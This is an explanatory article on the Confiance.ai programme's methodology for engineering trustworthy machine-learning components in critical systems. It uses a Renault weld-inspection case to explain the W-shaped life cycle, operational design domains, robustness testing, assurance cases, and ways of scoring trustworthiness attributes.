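# The Confiance.ai methodology and Body of Knowledge for engineering trustworthy AI

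## What Confiance.ai published and the engineering problem it addresses

Confiance.ai was a French industrial research programme that ran from January 2021 to September 2024. It studied how to engineer critical systems, such as aircraft, vehicles and factories, that contain machine learning (ML), software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Nine companies and four research organisations founded the programme, and the French state paid for about two thirds of it. It produced a methodology, a reference website called the Body of Knowledge, and many guidelines and software tools. The non-profit European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the work.

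### The weld inspection case

Renault supplied one of the programme's first test cases. Cameras on its production lines photograph the welds of car bodies, and a human operator inspects them for legal reasons related to passenger safety. This takes a lot of labour, so Renault wanted a component that would check each photograph first and leave fewer for the operator.

*Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the announcement of a 2025 public competition on the same problem, describes the component's three possible outputs: OK, KO (the weld has a defect) and "unknown" (the model is not sure). The dataset holds 22,851 photographs of three weld seams, and only 500 of them show a defect. A program that always answered OK would be right for almost 98% of the images but would be useless, because it would miss every defective weld. The scoring therefore gives a critical penalty for passing a defective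 weld as sound, higher on some seams than on others, while the penalty for an "unknown" can be lower.

Some of Renault's requirements are easy to specify. The competition rules set a brightness range, allow the seam to tilt up to 10 degrees either way and the part to sit up to 5 millimetres from its usual position, and require the answer "unknown" for any image outside the limits. They don't specify how much blur is allowed. The central requirement, recognising a defective weld, is much harder to specify because nobody has a rule that defines a defect pixel by pixel. With such a rule, an ordinary program would be enough. The developers instead give a learning algorithm thousands of photographs labelled with the correct answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the labels.

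Confiance.ai addressed AI-based critical systems, and an automated weld inspector is one example. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024), one of the programme's main papers on its method, defines such a system as one that combines at least one AI component with traditional software and whose failure leads to unacceptable circumstances, such as loss of life or severe economic damage. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, another paper from the programme, contrasts these systems with most everyday AI, whose failures remain socially and economically acceptable. The ML component is the part of the system that contains the trained model and the ordinary software around it, such as the code that prepares the photograph and passes doubtful cases to the operator.

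### Where conventional engineering falls short

Engineers of critical systems usually start from what the whole system has to do, break this into requirements for each component, and write code to meet each requirement. Then they test each component against its own requirements, assemble the components, test the assembly, and finally test the whole system against the needs they started from. Engineers call this sequence the V cycle because it forms a V when drawn with each test stage level with the requirements it checks.

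The climb involves both verification, which checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need where they use it. For the weld component, verification might mean showing that it misses no more than an agreed share of the defects in a set of test photographs. Validation would mean showing that operators on a working line inspect fewer welds without letting more bad ones through. A component can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if all the test photographs came from one well-lit line.

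The V cycle depends on traceability. In a conventional braking controller, an engineer can trace the requirement that the brake should release when a wheel locks to the lines of code that implement it, and then to the test that exercises those lines. Aviation software standards rest on the same assumption, and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* goes through the places where ML breaks it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that have to get such systems approved.

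A neural network's intended behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements. Its weights mean nothing to a human reader, so engineers cannot trace the chain of requirements down to individual weights. Structural coverage, a standard measure of test quality, also stops being useful. It records how much of a program the tests have exercised, so low coverage indicates untested code. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case, such as one photograph of a weld, can score 100%.

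Two further difficulties come later in development. Good results on data like the training set do not show how the model will behave on unusual inputs. Developers also train models on powerful computers and then run them on small embedded ones, and differences between the two environments can change the outputs slightly.

Even so, an ML model's behavior is not random. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are statistically consistent with its training data and that it treats similar inputs similarly. Two earlier aviation reports that they cite concluded that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own, which still leaves those methods a role. Much of the evidence must now concern the data, which raises questions that did not arise in code review. In *Building trust*, Chiaroni (2021), who then directed the state initiative behind Confiance.ai, raised several of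 these questions, including how representative the data are, how well they cover the field of use, and how many tests are "enough". He also argued that developers could not earn confidence by studying the algorithm alone, and that they had to treat data, algorithm and electronics as one system in the context where people would use it.

### What the general standards cover

Two international standards describe how engineers organise this sort of work. The current edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), sets out a common framework of processes and terms for the whole life of any system that people create. That edition has separate processes for integration, verification, validation, operation, maintenance and disposal. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 covers software, including software inside larger machines, from acquisition and development through to disposal. A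 new edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), came out in April 2026, and ISO withdrew the 2017 edition. The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), explains that the processes in the two standards have the same purposes and outcomes but different activities and tasks.

These documents are deliberately general. The software standard does not require any particular life-cycle model, development method or modelling approach, so a team can follow a V cycle or work in short agile iterations. Each industry's standards and companies' internal procedures provide the detail.

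That lower level was missing for ML. Awadid and colleagues found no detailed step-by-step guide to developing a critical system that includes ML, and they give two reasons. Systems engineering and ML engineering are weakly connected fields with different cultures, and nobody had yet formally described ML engineering processes, partly because the technology was changing so fast.

Their claim is narrower than it may look, because guidance of another kind did exist. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, had published concept papers with objectives for ML, including one that requires applicants to give quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. Such an objective defines what a team must demonstrate but not how to do it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a research project was still looking for practical ways to meet that one. Standards bodies were also working on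 the gap, and the programme built on their drafts. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, still lists one of these, the aviation standard ED-324 (also numbered ARP6983), as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the European Trustworthy AI Association compares the state of AI engineering with that of software at the end of the 1960s. According to the paper, software left the laboratory before anyone had defined processes for building it, and quality, costs and delays got out of control. Two NATO conferences in 1968 and 1969 then began a long series of methods, including the V cycle. The comparison is fair in that AI engineering has also lacked a method, and it suggests that the first one is unlikely to be the last.

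### The programme

Confiance.ai was one part of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of public investment programme for disruptive technology. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024), the programme's closing white paper, calls it the technological pillar, alongside pillars for standards and for evaluating applications. Work began in January 2021, and the public launch was on 1 July. *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), the launch press release, gives a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024 and more than 300 full-time equivalent staff at Saclay, near Paris, and Toulouse. The transport minister put the state's share at €30 million, from the public investment programme of the time. Later documents name France 2030, the national investment plan, as the funder.

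The nine founding companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The four research organisations were CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which led the programme. Laboratories, start-ups and smaller firms joined later through open calls, bringing the total to about fifty partners. The industrial partners gave the researchers real problems to work on. The firms that tried out the methods had also helped to pay for them and had a stake in their success.

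Six problems came first, according to *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), a progress report from October of the first year:

- scene understanding from cameras
- visual inspection of welds
- prediction of demand for liquid air
- interpretation of aerial photographs
- visual industrial control
- collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The partners spent most of that first year surveying existing research and tools. In the later years, they described the industrial cases, built components to assess trustworthiness (roughly, whether a system verifiably meets people's expectations), and wrote the guidelines and the end-to-end method.

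On 7 March 2024 the founding members publicly presented the methodology and the catalogue of components and opened them to researchers and industry, according to IRT SystemX's release *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). Awadid and colleagues wrote in their paper of the same year that the methodology did not yet cover every engineering step. The programme closed in September 2024 (IRT Saint Exupéry, *Confiance.AI Project*).

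### What it published

The March 2024 release groups four different outputs under the phrase "tool-based methods", which makes them easy to confuse. A team would use each one differently.

The end-to-end methodology sets out what to do and in what order, from specifying a system to operating it. It consists of engineering activities, the roles responsible for them, and the items that pass from one activity to the next. Confiance.ai built it with model-based systems engineering (MBSE), which keeps requirements, design and verification in linked formal models rather than in separate documents. When a requirement changes, engineers can follow the links to every design element and test that depends on it.

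Engineers normally use MBSE to describe a product such as an aircraft. Awadid and colleagues used it to describe the engineering work itself and the software workbench that would support it. They adapted an existing method, Arcadia, and commissioned a plug-in for its modelling tool, Capella, because the standard version could not express all the relations they needed. They took the overall structure from the draft standards and the detail from documents by the programme's research teams and interviews with them.

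The Body of Knowledge is a public website where engineers can read about the methodology. *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge* (Mattioli, Tachet et al., 2024) describes it as a guide to the life cycle of AI-based critical systems, with the concepts, terms, standards and activities that the methodology relies on. For example, an engineer who sees the word "robustness" in the description of an activity can look up what the programme means by it.

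The guidelines cover narrower questions, such as how to make a model explainable or fit one onto an embedded processor. They are not clearly separate from the methodology, because Awadid and colleagues also call the formal activities and processes themselves "methodological guidelines".

The tools are software. Four examples from the brochure IRT SystemX (2025) give an idea of the range:

| Tool | What it does | Industrial use |
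| --- | --- | --- |
| DebiAI | Explores datasets, looks for bias and evaluates models in context | Tests on cases from Thales and Safran |
| DQM | Measures data quality, for example how representative or diverse a dataset is | Part of the engineering methods of Naval Group and Valeo |
| NeuralDE | Cleans raindrops, snowflakes and similar noise from images before they reach a model | In Air Liquide's production pipeline |
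| TADkit | Compares and combines more than ten methods of finding anomalies in time series | Cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group |

The tools in the catalogue vary a good deal in maturity, so a team should check a tool's maturity before choosing it. NeuralDE runs in production, while IRT SystemX rates TADkit at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, meaning an experimental proof of concept.

For the March 2024 release the partners sorted the components into nine functional sets:

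1. end-to-end engineering
2. data life-cycle management
3. model and component life-cycle management
4. component evaluation
5. component rollout
6. operating system management
7. robustness
8. explicability
9. uncertainty quantification

The sixth name is probably an awkward translation of a phrase for managing a system in operation, rather than a reference to software like Linux. Sets 1 to 6 follow the stages of engineering work, while sets 7 to 9 are technical properties of a model. A robustness test for the weld component could therefore belong under component evaluation or robustness, so someone searching by set may need to check both.

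In October 2021 the partners had about 20 technological or methodological components. By 7 November 2025 the European Trustworthy AI Association counted more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which the programme had applied in over a dozen industrial cases. With so few cases for so many items, most items have probably been tried only once or twice, if at all.

The collection is also limited in scope. Awadid and colleagues deliberately restricted "AI" to machine learning, the technique that industry most wanted to build into its systems. Morvan notes that the programme did not address generative AI as a subject, though some results also apply to it. In June 2026 IRT SystemX announced CSIA, a 48-month project to extend the methodology to generative AI and to hybrid systems that combine neural networks with physical models or symbolic reasoning (*Industrial and responsible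 AI*, 2026).

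## Taking a machine-learning component through the life cycle

Confiance.ai kept the V cycle for the whole system but changed the bottom, where programmers would normally write code. For an ML model, the methodology uses a W cycle, which is two V's side by side. Engineers go down the first V from the model's requirements through data preparation to training, then go back up by evaluating the trained model. They go down the second V by turning that model into software or hardware for the target machine, then go back up by testing it there.

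The W has a peak in the middle because much of an ML design is the set of trained weights, which nobody can check until training is over. In conventional software, reviewers can read the design before anyone writes the code. In a paper on robustness, which Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025) published in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, Awadid and Robert explain that engineers following the W evaluate the model as an algorithm before they implement it as software. If a team skipped that check and the weld inspector then missed defects when running on the factory's own computer, the team would not know whether the training or the conversion was at fault.

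After the programme's first year, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, described most of the steps. Thales, one of the founding companies, adds detail to several of them in its January 2026 white paper, *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*.

### Specifying the system and the component

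System engineers first set requirements for the whole system and define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it must work as required. Data engineers need the ODD to plan what data to collect, testers need it to choose test cases, and operators need it to know when not to rely on the system. For Renault's weld inspector, the competition's limits on brightness, tilt and position amount to a partial ODD, which lacks a limit on blur.

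Thales engineers refine the ODD from the operating conditions of the whole system, and they also analyse the data to see which conditions occur there. If the two sets of conditions differ, either some photographs are missing or the data contain a condition that nobody had specified. A common mistake is to define the ODD as whatever the training data cover. The data then pass every coverage check, but if all the photographs come from the day shift, the specification omits the night shift without anyone deciding to exclude it.

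An ODD can also be too wide. Mattioli and colleagues warn that many interacting conditions could require millions of test samples in the worst case. Narrowing the ODD makes testing feasible, but the component then has to hand more cases to a person.

The next step turns the system's requirements into requirements for the ML component. Mattioli and colleagues divide these into data requirements and model requirements, and every requirement passed down from the system must lead to at least one of them. This restores some of the traceability that ML breaks. Engineers can trace "find defects under factory lighting" to a data requirement (photographs of each seam across the brightness range) and a model requirement (a maximum share of missed defects across that range).

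Model requirements need numbers and tolerances, because a tester can't check a requirement like "robust to blur". Engineers also tend to add requirements during design, for instance that the component should reject images below a certain sharpness. They have to record why they added each one and send it back to the safety engineers, who would otherwise assess a component that differs from the real one.

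### Data, training and evaluation

Data engineers translate the ODD into a list of attributes, such as seam, brightness and tilt, and describe every sample using these attributes. They can then see which combinations have few or no examples. They produce three separate datasets: a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set for the final assessment. The ML engineers use the first two, and the evaluators need a test set that was not used for tuning.

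Rare cases make this split difficult. If a team holds back a fifth of the 500 defective welds for testing, it has 100, or about 33 per seam if evenly spread, and one missed weld changes a seam's miss rate by about three percentage points. For small datasets, Mattioli and colleagues suggest k-fold validation, in which engineers divide the data into *k* equal parts and train *k* times, leaving out a different part each time. This makes better use of the scarce examples but can't supply kinds of defect the dataset lacks.

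ML engineers then choose a type of model, train it and adjust its settings. They also decide whether the application needs a model that people can interpret, since that narrows the choice. They pass the trained model to the evaluators. The best-known failure is overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. Ordinary software bugs can also cause failures, and Mattioli and colleagues cite studies that found many in the most widely used deep-learning frameworks. Engineers cannot tell from a wrong output alone whether the data, the training program or the framework caused it.

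Evaluation produces a report that compares the model's measured properties with its requirements. Implementation engineers need the report because the accepted model becomes their design specification, and safety engineers need it as evidence. Mattioli and colleagues point out that the usual ML tests on held-out data check whether the algorithm is technically sound but have little connection to the operating constraints that the system engineers wrote down. A model can score well on average and still perform poorly in one part of the ODD.

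### Implementation and operation

Implementation engineers fit the accepted model onto the target hardware. IRT Saint Exupéry lists the constraints for embedded processors: size, weight, power consumption, response time, reliability, certification and cost. Teams usually find a configuration that meets them all through past experience, analysis and, above all, experiment. To save memory or time, they may remove some of the model's connections or store its weights with fewer digits, and either change can alter its outputs. Thales therefore reruns the original test data on the target hardware, and also tests worst-case execution time, delay, memory and power.

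System engineers next integrate the component and work up the right side of the system's V-model. They check it together with the cameras, the conventional software and the operator, and then validate the whole system where it will be used. If the component behaves differently there, the team may have to go back as far as the specification.

Deployment delivers a working system along with arrangements for monitoring and maintenance. The operators and the maintenance team need these because conditions change, as when a new camera or a new type of steel could make the old training data unrepresentative. Monitoring software checks for inputs outside the ODD and can raise an alert, switch to a backup or reduce what the system does. The weld component's "unknown" answer is a simple example. Monitoring also uses computing power, so Thales warns against a monitor that slows down the function it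 protects.

### How the programme modelled the method

Awadid and colleagues took the order of these steps from draft versions of ISO/IEC 5338 and SAE's AS6983. They added a research team's method to this sequence only once the method was mature enough.

ISO/IEC 5338 covers the life cycle of AI systems. The final text, ISO/IEC (2023), came out on 20 December 2023, and the British standards catalogue lists it as current. It builds on the two general life-cycle standards, 15288 and 12207, and adds processes specific to AI. A team can still use the general standards for the conventional parts of its system. Awadid and Robert align the main steps with the published edition, so this part of the methodology is no longer based on a draft.

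AS6983, the aviation document, is the unfinished draft now numbered ED-324. It began as an Aerospace Standard and has become a recommended practice. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, reports about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a target date of June 2026. That date has since slipped to December. When the draft went out for EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), its title still referred to "AI" and "certification approval". EUROCAE's current title refers to machine learning and to "development and assurance considerations".

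Its scope is also narrow. According to the 2025 draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. It applies only up to development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of rigour. If the hazard assessment requires a higher level, the team cannot use the document. It therefore excludes functions whose failure would be catastrophic, although these are the clearest examples of what Confiance.ai calls critical.

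Arcadia describes a system from four perspectives, starting with what its users need. Here the system was the software workbench and the users were engineers, so the need was the engineering work itself. The four perspectives became:

| Arcadia perspective | What it describes here |
| --- | --- |
| Operational analysis | The engineering activities and processes that the workbench must support |
| System analysis | The functions that the workbench must offer for them |
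| Logical architecture | The abstract resources behind those functions |
| Physical architecture | The actual resources, mainly the programme's software tools |

A simple process-drawing language could have captured the top row, but Awadid and colleagues also wanted to model the other three so that each tool would have a traceable reason to exist. By early 2024 they had worked mostly on the top row and left the rest for future work. The programme was already assembling the workbench by then, before the full model that should have justified its tools was complete.

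### Robustness, from the top level down

The diagrams in Capella, Arcadia's modelling tool, let an engineer zoom in on any step. Awadid and colleagues show this with robustness, a model's ability to keep performing despite disturbances to its input. One top-level activity is "Evaluate the trained ML Model". Opening it shows an activity for each property of interest, including robustness. Opening the robustness activity leads to evaluation by sampling and perturbation, and at that level the individual tasks correspond to tools.

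The ML engineer who carries out this lowest level needs a requirement in the right form, namely the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour for a given strength of disturbance. Suppose the weld inspector finds 96% of defects in clear test photographs, and the requirement allows a loss of two percentage points under a stated amount of blur. The engineer notes the type of problem, data and disturbance, picks a suitable tool, blurs the test photographs, runs the model on them and compares the results. The next move depends on the size of the loss:

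- If the model still finds 95%, it meets the requirement.
- If it finds 93%, slightly too few, the engineer reduces the blur and repeats the test until the loss is within two points.
- If it finds 60%, the engineer reports the failure and stops.

Awadid and Robert don't define "slightly", so a team should set that boundary before it sees any results. By reducing the blur, the team learns how much the model can take, but the model still doesn't meet the original requirement. The team must then retrain the model, improve the camera or agree a narrower ODD with the system engineers. Alternatively, the engineer can test at every blur strength down to almost zero, regardless of the threshold, which takes longer but gives more complete results.

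The programme lists seven supporting tools. AIMOS imitates physical faults such as camera vibration, poor focus and dead pixels. Another tool runs adversarial attacks, which are tiny input changes calculated to fool the model, and a third watermarks models to prove ownership. Awadid and Robert report trials of the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control. They call the trials highly valuable and say that feedback led to improvements in AIMOS, but the results are confidential.

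Testing covers only the disturbed images that someone has tried. Formal verification goes further by analysing the inside of the model mathematically. It might prove, for one photograph, that no brightness change within a set range can alter the model's answer, even at values no tester would think of. The proof does not extend to other photographs or to kinds of disturbance that the engineers did not express mathematically.

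Such proofs take a lot of resources, and some models are too complex for them or have no formal specification to prove. The programme therefore recommends testing first and attempting a proof only if the results are good. A single bad test result within the range disproves the property, and finding one takes far fewer resources than a failed proof.

### Turning results into an assurance case

A robustness report supports one small claim. To argue that a system is fit for use, engineers build an assurance case, which Mattioli and colleagues define as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended in a defined environment. They start from the property they want to show and break it into smaller claims until each is simple enough to support directly. For the weld inspector, the top claim might be that it passes no more than an agreed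 share of defective welds. The claims under it could include these:

- The ODD matches conditions on the production line.
- The test photographs cover the ODD.
- The model misses few enough defects in those photographs.
- Blur up to the specified strength adds no more than the permitted loss.
- The version on the factory computer gives equivalent answers.
- The component answers "unknown" outside the ODD.

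The robustness report supports only the claim about blur, and only if someone has specified how strong the blur is. Setting out the argument shows such gaps. IRT Saint Exupéry considers the method especially suited to AI because engineers cannot yet rely on long-established practice and standards alone. Its researchers implemented the method in Capella, which puts the claims in the same model as the design and the tests.

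For the upper levels of the argument, Mattioli and colleagues discuss three properties from a US Federal Aviation Administration initiative. The intended functions must be right for the system, the implementation must carry them out correctly, and anything beyond them must have no unacceptable effect on safety. These properties are too abstract to use without refinement. The third looks particularly hard to establish for a neural network, since nobody can identify which weights the intended behaviour doesn't need.

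### What the industrial trials showed

IRT SystemX described three trials in the March 2024 release, all in the companies' own engineering systems. One was at Renault, which had already shown that automatic weld inspection was feasible, but whose quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially critical ones. The partners applied the programme's components for evaluating robustness, explainability and monitoring. IRT SystemX calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The release gives no error rates and does not report whether the managers changed their minds.

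Air Liquide counts gas bottles automatically for its inventory, and rain, snow and darkness caused errors. The company removed droplets and snowflakes from the images and converted night scenes to look like day, so the existing model needed no further training. Night-shift errors fell and precision rose above 98%. Precision normally means the share of counted bottles that were really bottles, so a model with that score could still miss some. The size of the improvement is unknown without the earlier error rate or the number of images. The result is mainly evidence for image cleaning, which is the job of one tool, rather than for the whole methodology.

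Thales worked on finding objects of interest in aerial images. It checked the algorithm's correctness, added synthetic images to the training data, and used the programme's trust attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. IRT SystemX describes these as first steps towards industrial use and publishes no measurements.

Awadid and colleagues were more cautious in early 2024. They noted that some steps were still not covered and that the partners had tried each method only by itself. The partners had yet to test a succession of activities, with different methods and tools, on the same case. Renault's trial may have begun to fill that gap, but the components that IRT SystemX names all belong to evaluation and monitoring, so they don't cover the full path of one machine-learning component from specification to operation.

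### Thales's 2026 version

A Thales white paper keeps the W-shaped life cycle and takes its machine-learning diagram directly from the Body of Knowledge. Juliette Mattioli, its lead author, also chaired the programme's steering committee, so the paper shows that a founder still uses the approach but is not an independent endorsement.

The approach extends beyond machine learning to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge, and to hybrids of the two. Complex reasoning systems go through the W, while simple rule-based systems can stay with existing standards. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, an article about the white paper, also adds a first step, which is to decide which functions should use AI at all. Flight controls on commercial aircraft, for example, do not use it.

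The larger change comes after deployment. Thales expects to rely more on checks during operation as systems become more autonomous, because designers cannot foresee everything. It also concedes that a team can't repeat the whole W for every update. In its example, an enemy covers tanks with vegetation overnight, and by morning a detection model starts missing them. Thales wants shorter, incremental qualification for such cases, but it has no finished procedure and calls for research with the certification authorities.

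A single pass through the W also raises doubts. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism of the W-shaped process in the European aviation regulator's guidance. The critics accept the general process but object that engineers can verify some of its objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

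## Choosing trustworthiness attributes and combining them into a score

The broadest property that an assurance case can support in the programme's work is trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) takes this definition from a draft ISO standard and distinguishes trustworthiness from trust, which is a person's partly subjective willingness to rely on a system. Engineers judge trustworthiness on evidence about the system. People may therefore distrust a good weld-inspection system, or trust a poor one simply because it has not failed yet.

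Engineers can't test a system against the definition until they know who the stakeholders are and what they expect. An operator may want fewer photographs to check, while a safety engineer wants no missed defects. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) adds that a safety engineer, a data engineer and an AI scientist may each mean something different by "accuracy". The programme therefore divided trustworthiness into attributes, narrower properties that a team can define and assess one at a time.

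### The six macro-attributes

Awadid and colleagues list six macro-attributes, meaning attributes that a team assesses by combining several narrower ones. They relate the list to the seven requirements that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019, though the match is loose:

| Macro-attribute | What a team assesses | Closest EU requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data, information and knowledge quality | Whether the material behind the model is complete, correct and representative | Privacy and data governance |
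| Dependability | Whether people can justifiably rely on the service, including its reliability, availability, safety and security | Technical robustness and safety |
| Operability | How well the system works in production, and how easily people can use, monitor and maintain it | None |
| Robustness | Whether the system keeps performing under abnormal inputs or conditions | Technical robustness and safety |
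| Explainability and interpretability | Whether people can understand the model or the reasons for its answers | Transparency |
| Human control | Whether the system stays under human oversight and respects people's autonomy | Human agency and oversight |

Three EU requirements have no row of their own: fairness, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being. Awadid and colleagues discuss fairness and privacy under human oversight, so a team can still cover them, but a team working only from the list of six could overlook them.

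The programme also grouped the attributes in other ways. A poster by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, sorted them by engineering discipline and put robustness with safety and cybersecurity. The 2023 paper used a tree with four branches:

- technology, such as accuracy, robustness, safety and security
- interaction, such as usability and explainability
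- ethics, such as fairness, privacy and accountability
- trusted intermediaries, which covers quality assurance, audits and certification

Mattioli and colleagues concede that explainability could also go under ethics and that their choice was arbitrary. The grouping affects how much each attribute counts when a team uses the tree to compute a score. If the team weights the four branches equally and splits technology equally among its four attributes, robustness counts for about 6% of the total. With six equally weighted macro-attributes, it counts for almost 17%. A team should therefore settle the tree before it discusses weights, and it can't compare scores from different trees.

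### Attaching a metric or a proof to each attribute

In the programme's assessment, engineers build a tree of attributes, decide how to assess each attribute at the bottom, convert the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combine them. They choose the attributes to suit the operational design domain (ODD), the intended use and the stakeholders' roles, so an aircraft and a car can need different trees.

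Awadid and colleagues describe the structure in a meta-model, a diagram of the kinds of concept involved and how they relate. Each macro-attribute has an aggregation method. Each attribute at the bottom, called a leaf, has either a metric or an "expected proof" that an assessor can observe. For the weld inspector, the share of missed defects would be a metric, and a record showing that operators can overrule the component could serve as a proof.

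Proofs are necessary because many attributes have no accepted metric. Delaborde (2022), presenting the programme's work at an AI safety workshop, noted that scores and methods exist for some attributes, such as reliability. Explainability is harder to assess because a team can measure how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour but has to ask the people who use the explanation whether it is useful.

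Data quality has some of the simplest formulas. Completeness is the number of values present divided by the number that should be there. If 40 out of 1,000 weld records lack a seam name, completeness is 960/1,000, or 0.96. This formula only counts gaps in existing records, so a dataset with every field filled in would score 1 even if it contained no night-shift images. The definition in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is closer to what an engineer needs, because it is based on how far a dataset covers the operational design domain (ODD).

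The correctness of a single value is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the recorded value and the true one. A perfect record scores 1, and larger errors bring the score towards 0. The result depends on the unit, however. Suppose a record gives a weld's length as 52 millimetres when it is really 50:

| How the team expresses *d* | *d* | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In millimetres | 2 | 0.33 |
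| In centimetres | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| As a share of a 5-millimetre tolerance | 0.4 | 0.71 |

The error is the same in every row, but only the last version is safe to use, because dividing by a tolerance removes the unit. Setting the tolerance also requires the team to decide how large an error must be to matter.

For a classifier such as the weld inspector, the two basic metrics are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged welds that are defective. Recall is the share of defective welds that the model flags. If a test set contains 100 defective welds and the model flags 120 welds, 90 of them correctly, precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and recall is 90/100, or 0.90.

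The 2023 paper wrongly says that a precision near 1 means the model missed no true positives, which is what a recall near 1 means. A model that correctly flagged a single weld would have a precision of 1 but miss the other 99 defects. Awadid and colleagues give the correct formulas for both metrics. They also define the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both metrics are high. In the earlier example, it is 0.82.

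### Combining the values

Before combining attributes, engineers have to make their values comparable. A recall of 0.90 and a response time of 0.2 seconds cannot be compared until someone decides how satisfactory each one is. Mattioli and colleagues recommend the MACBETH technique, which builds a scale from stakeholders' judgements of how much better one level is than another. On this scale, 0 means the property is absent and 1 means complete satisfaction. The converted values therefore reflect stakeholders' preferences before anyone chooses a weight. A recall of 0.90 might convert to 0.8 for detecting cosmetic scratches but to 0.1 for detecting faults in welds that hold a car together.

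Combining the values is a problem in multi-criteria decision aiding (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria that may conflict. Engineers usually use a weighted sum, multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. This assumes that the criteria do not interact, so an extra 0.1 on robustness is worth the same whether explainability is very good or very poor.

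The Choquet integral avoids that assumption by giving weights to groups of attributes as well as to single ones. With two attributes, it multiplies the lower value, which the system reaches on both, by the weight of the pair. It then adds the difference between the two values, multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring attribute.

In an illustrative case, system A scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.3 on explainability, while system B scores 0.6 on both. The pair of attributes has a weight of 1. If each attribute alone has a weight of 0.3, A gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, where 0.6 is the difference between its two scores. B's two scores are equal, so it gets 0.60 whatever the single weights are.

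| Rule | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Choquet integral, 0.3 for each attribute alone | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Choquet integral, 0.7 for each attribute alone | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Stakeholders can set high single weights if they think one strong attribute largely makes up for a weak one, or low single weights if they see little use in one attribute without the other, for instance because operators won't act on answers they can't understand.

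Labreuche (2008), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, shows mathematically that the Choquet integral is the only rule that fits certain information about a decision maker's preferences and meets a few intuitive conditions. This supports the form of the rule, but a team still has to find the weights, and their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Two attributes need two weights and six need 62, not counting the weight of the full set. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, uses a simpler version that allows interactions only between pairs, which for six attributes reduces the number of weights from 62 to 20.

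Even the full Choquet integral can be too rigid. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) gives the example of a dean who ranks students by their marks in mathematics and physics. A Choquet integral can represent the dean's preferences within each of two groups of students, but representing both groups together requires a generalised form whose weights change with the level of the marks. Engineers may have similar preferences, since a strength that compensates for a slight weakness may not compensate for a severe one.

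Confiance.ai never settled on a rule for combining attributes into a score. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as work in progress. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) applies tropical algebra, a kind of arithmetic in which the maximum or minimum replaces addition, to robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) builds a framework around the same three properties and describes many of its metrics as "non-aggregative". A team that follows the four steps must therefore choose its own method for the last one.

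### The case for and against a single score

A team choosing between two models weighs the attributes against each other whether or not it writes down how. A formula makes the trade-offs explicit, so a safety engineer can see a weight and object to it. A single number is also easier to use. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) argues that assessments on many criteria are realistic but that their complexity may put users off. Its method derives one score from the characteristics that users value. On two existing assessments of large language models, the method did better than both plain averaging and Pareto optimality, which rules out only options that another option matches or beats on every criterion.

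The score still depends on whose preferences the team elicits. The measurements for systems A and B stayed the same, but changing the weights changed which system scored higher. If the operators prefer one set of weights and the safety engineers prefer the other, averaging the two gives a score that represents neither group.

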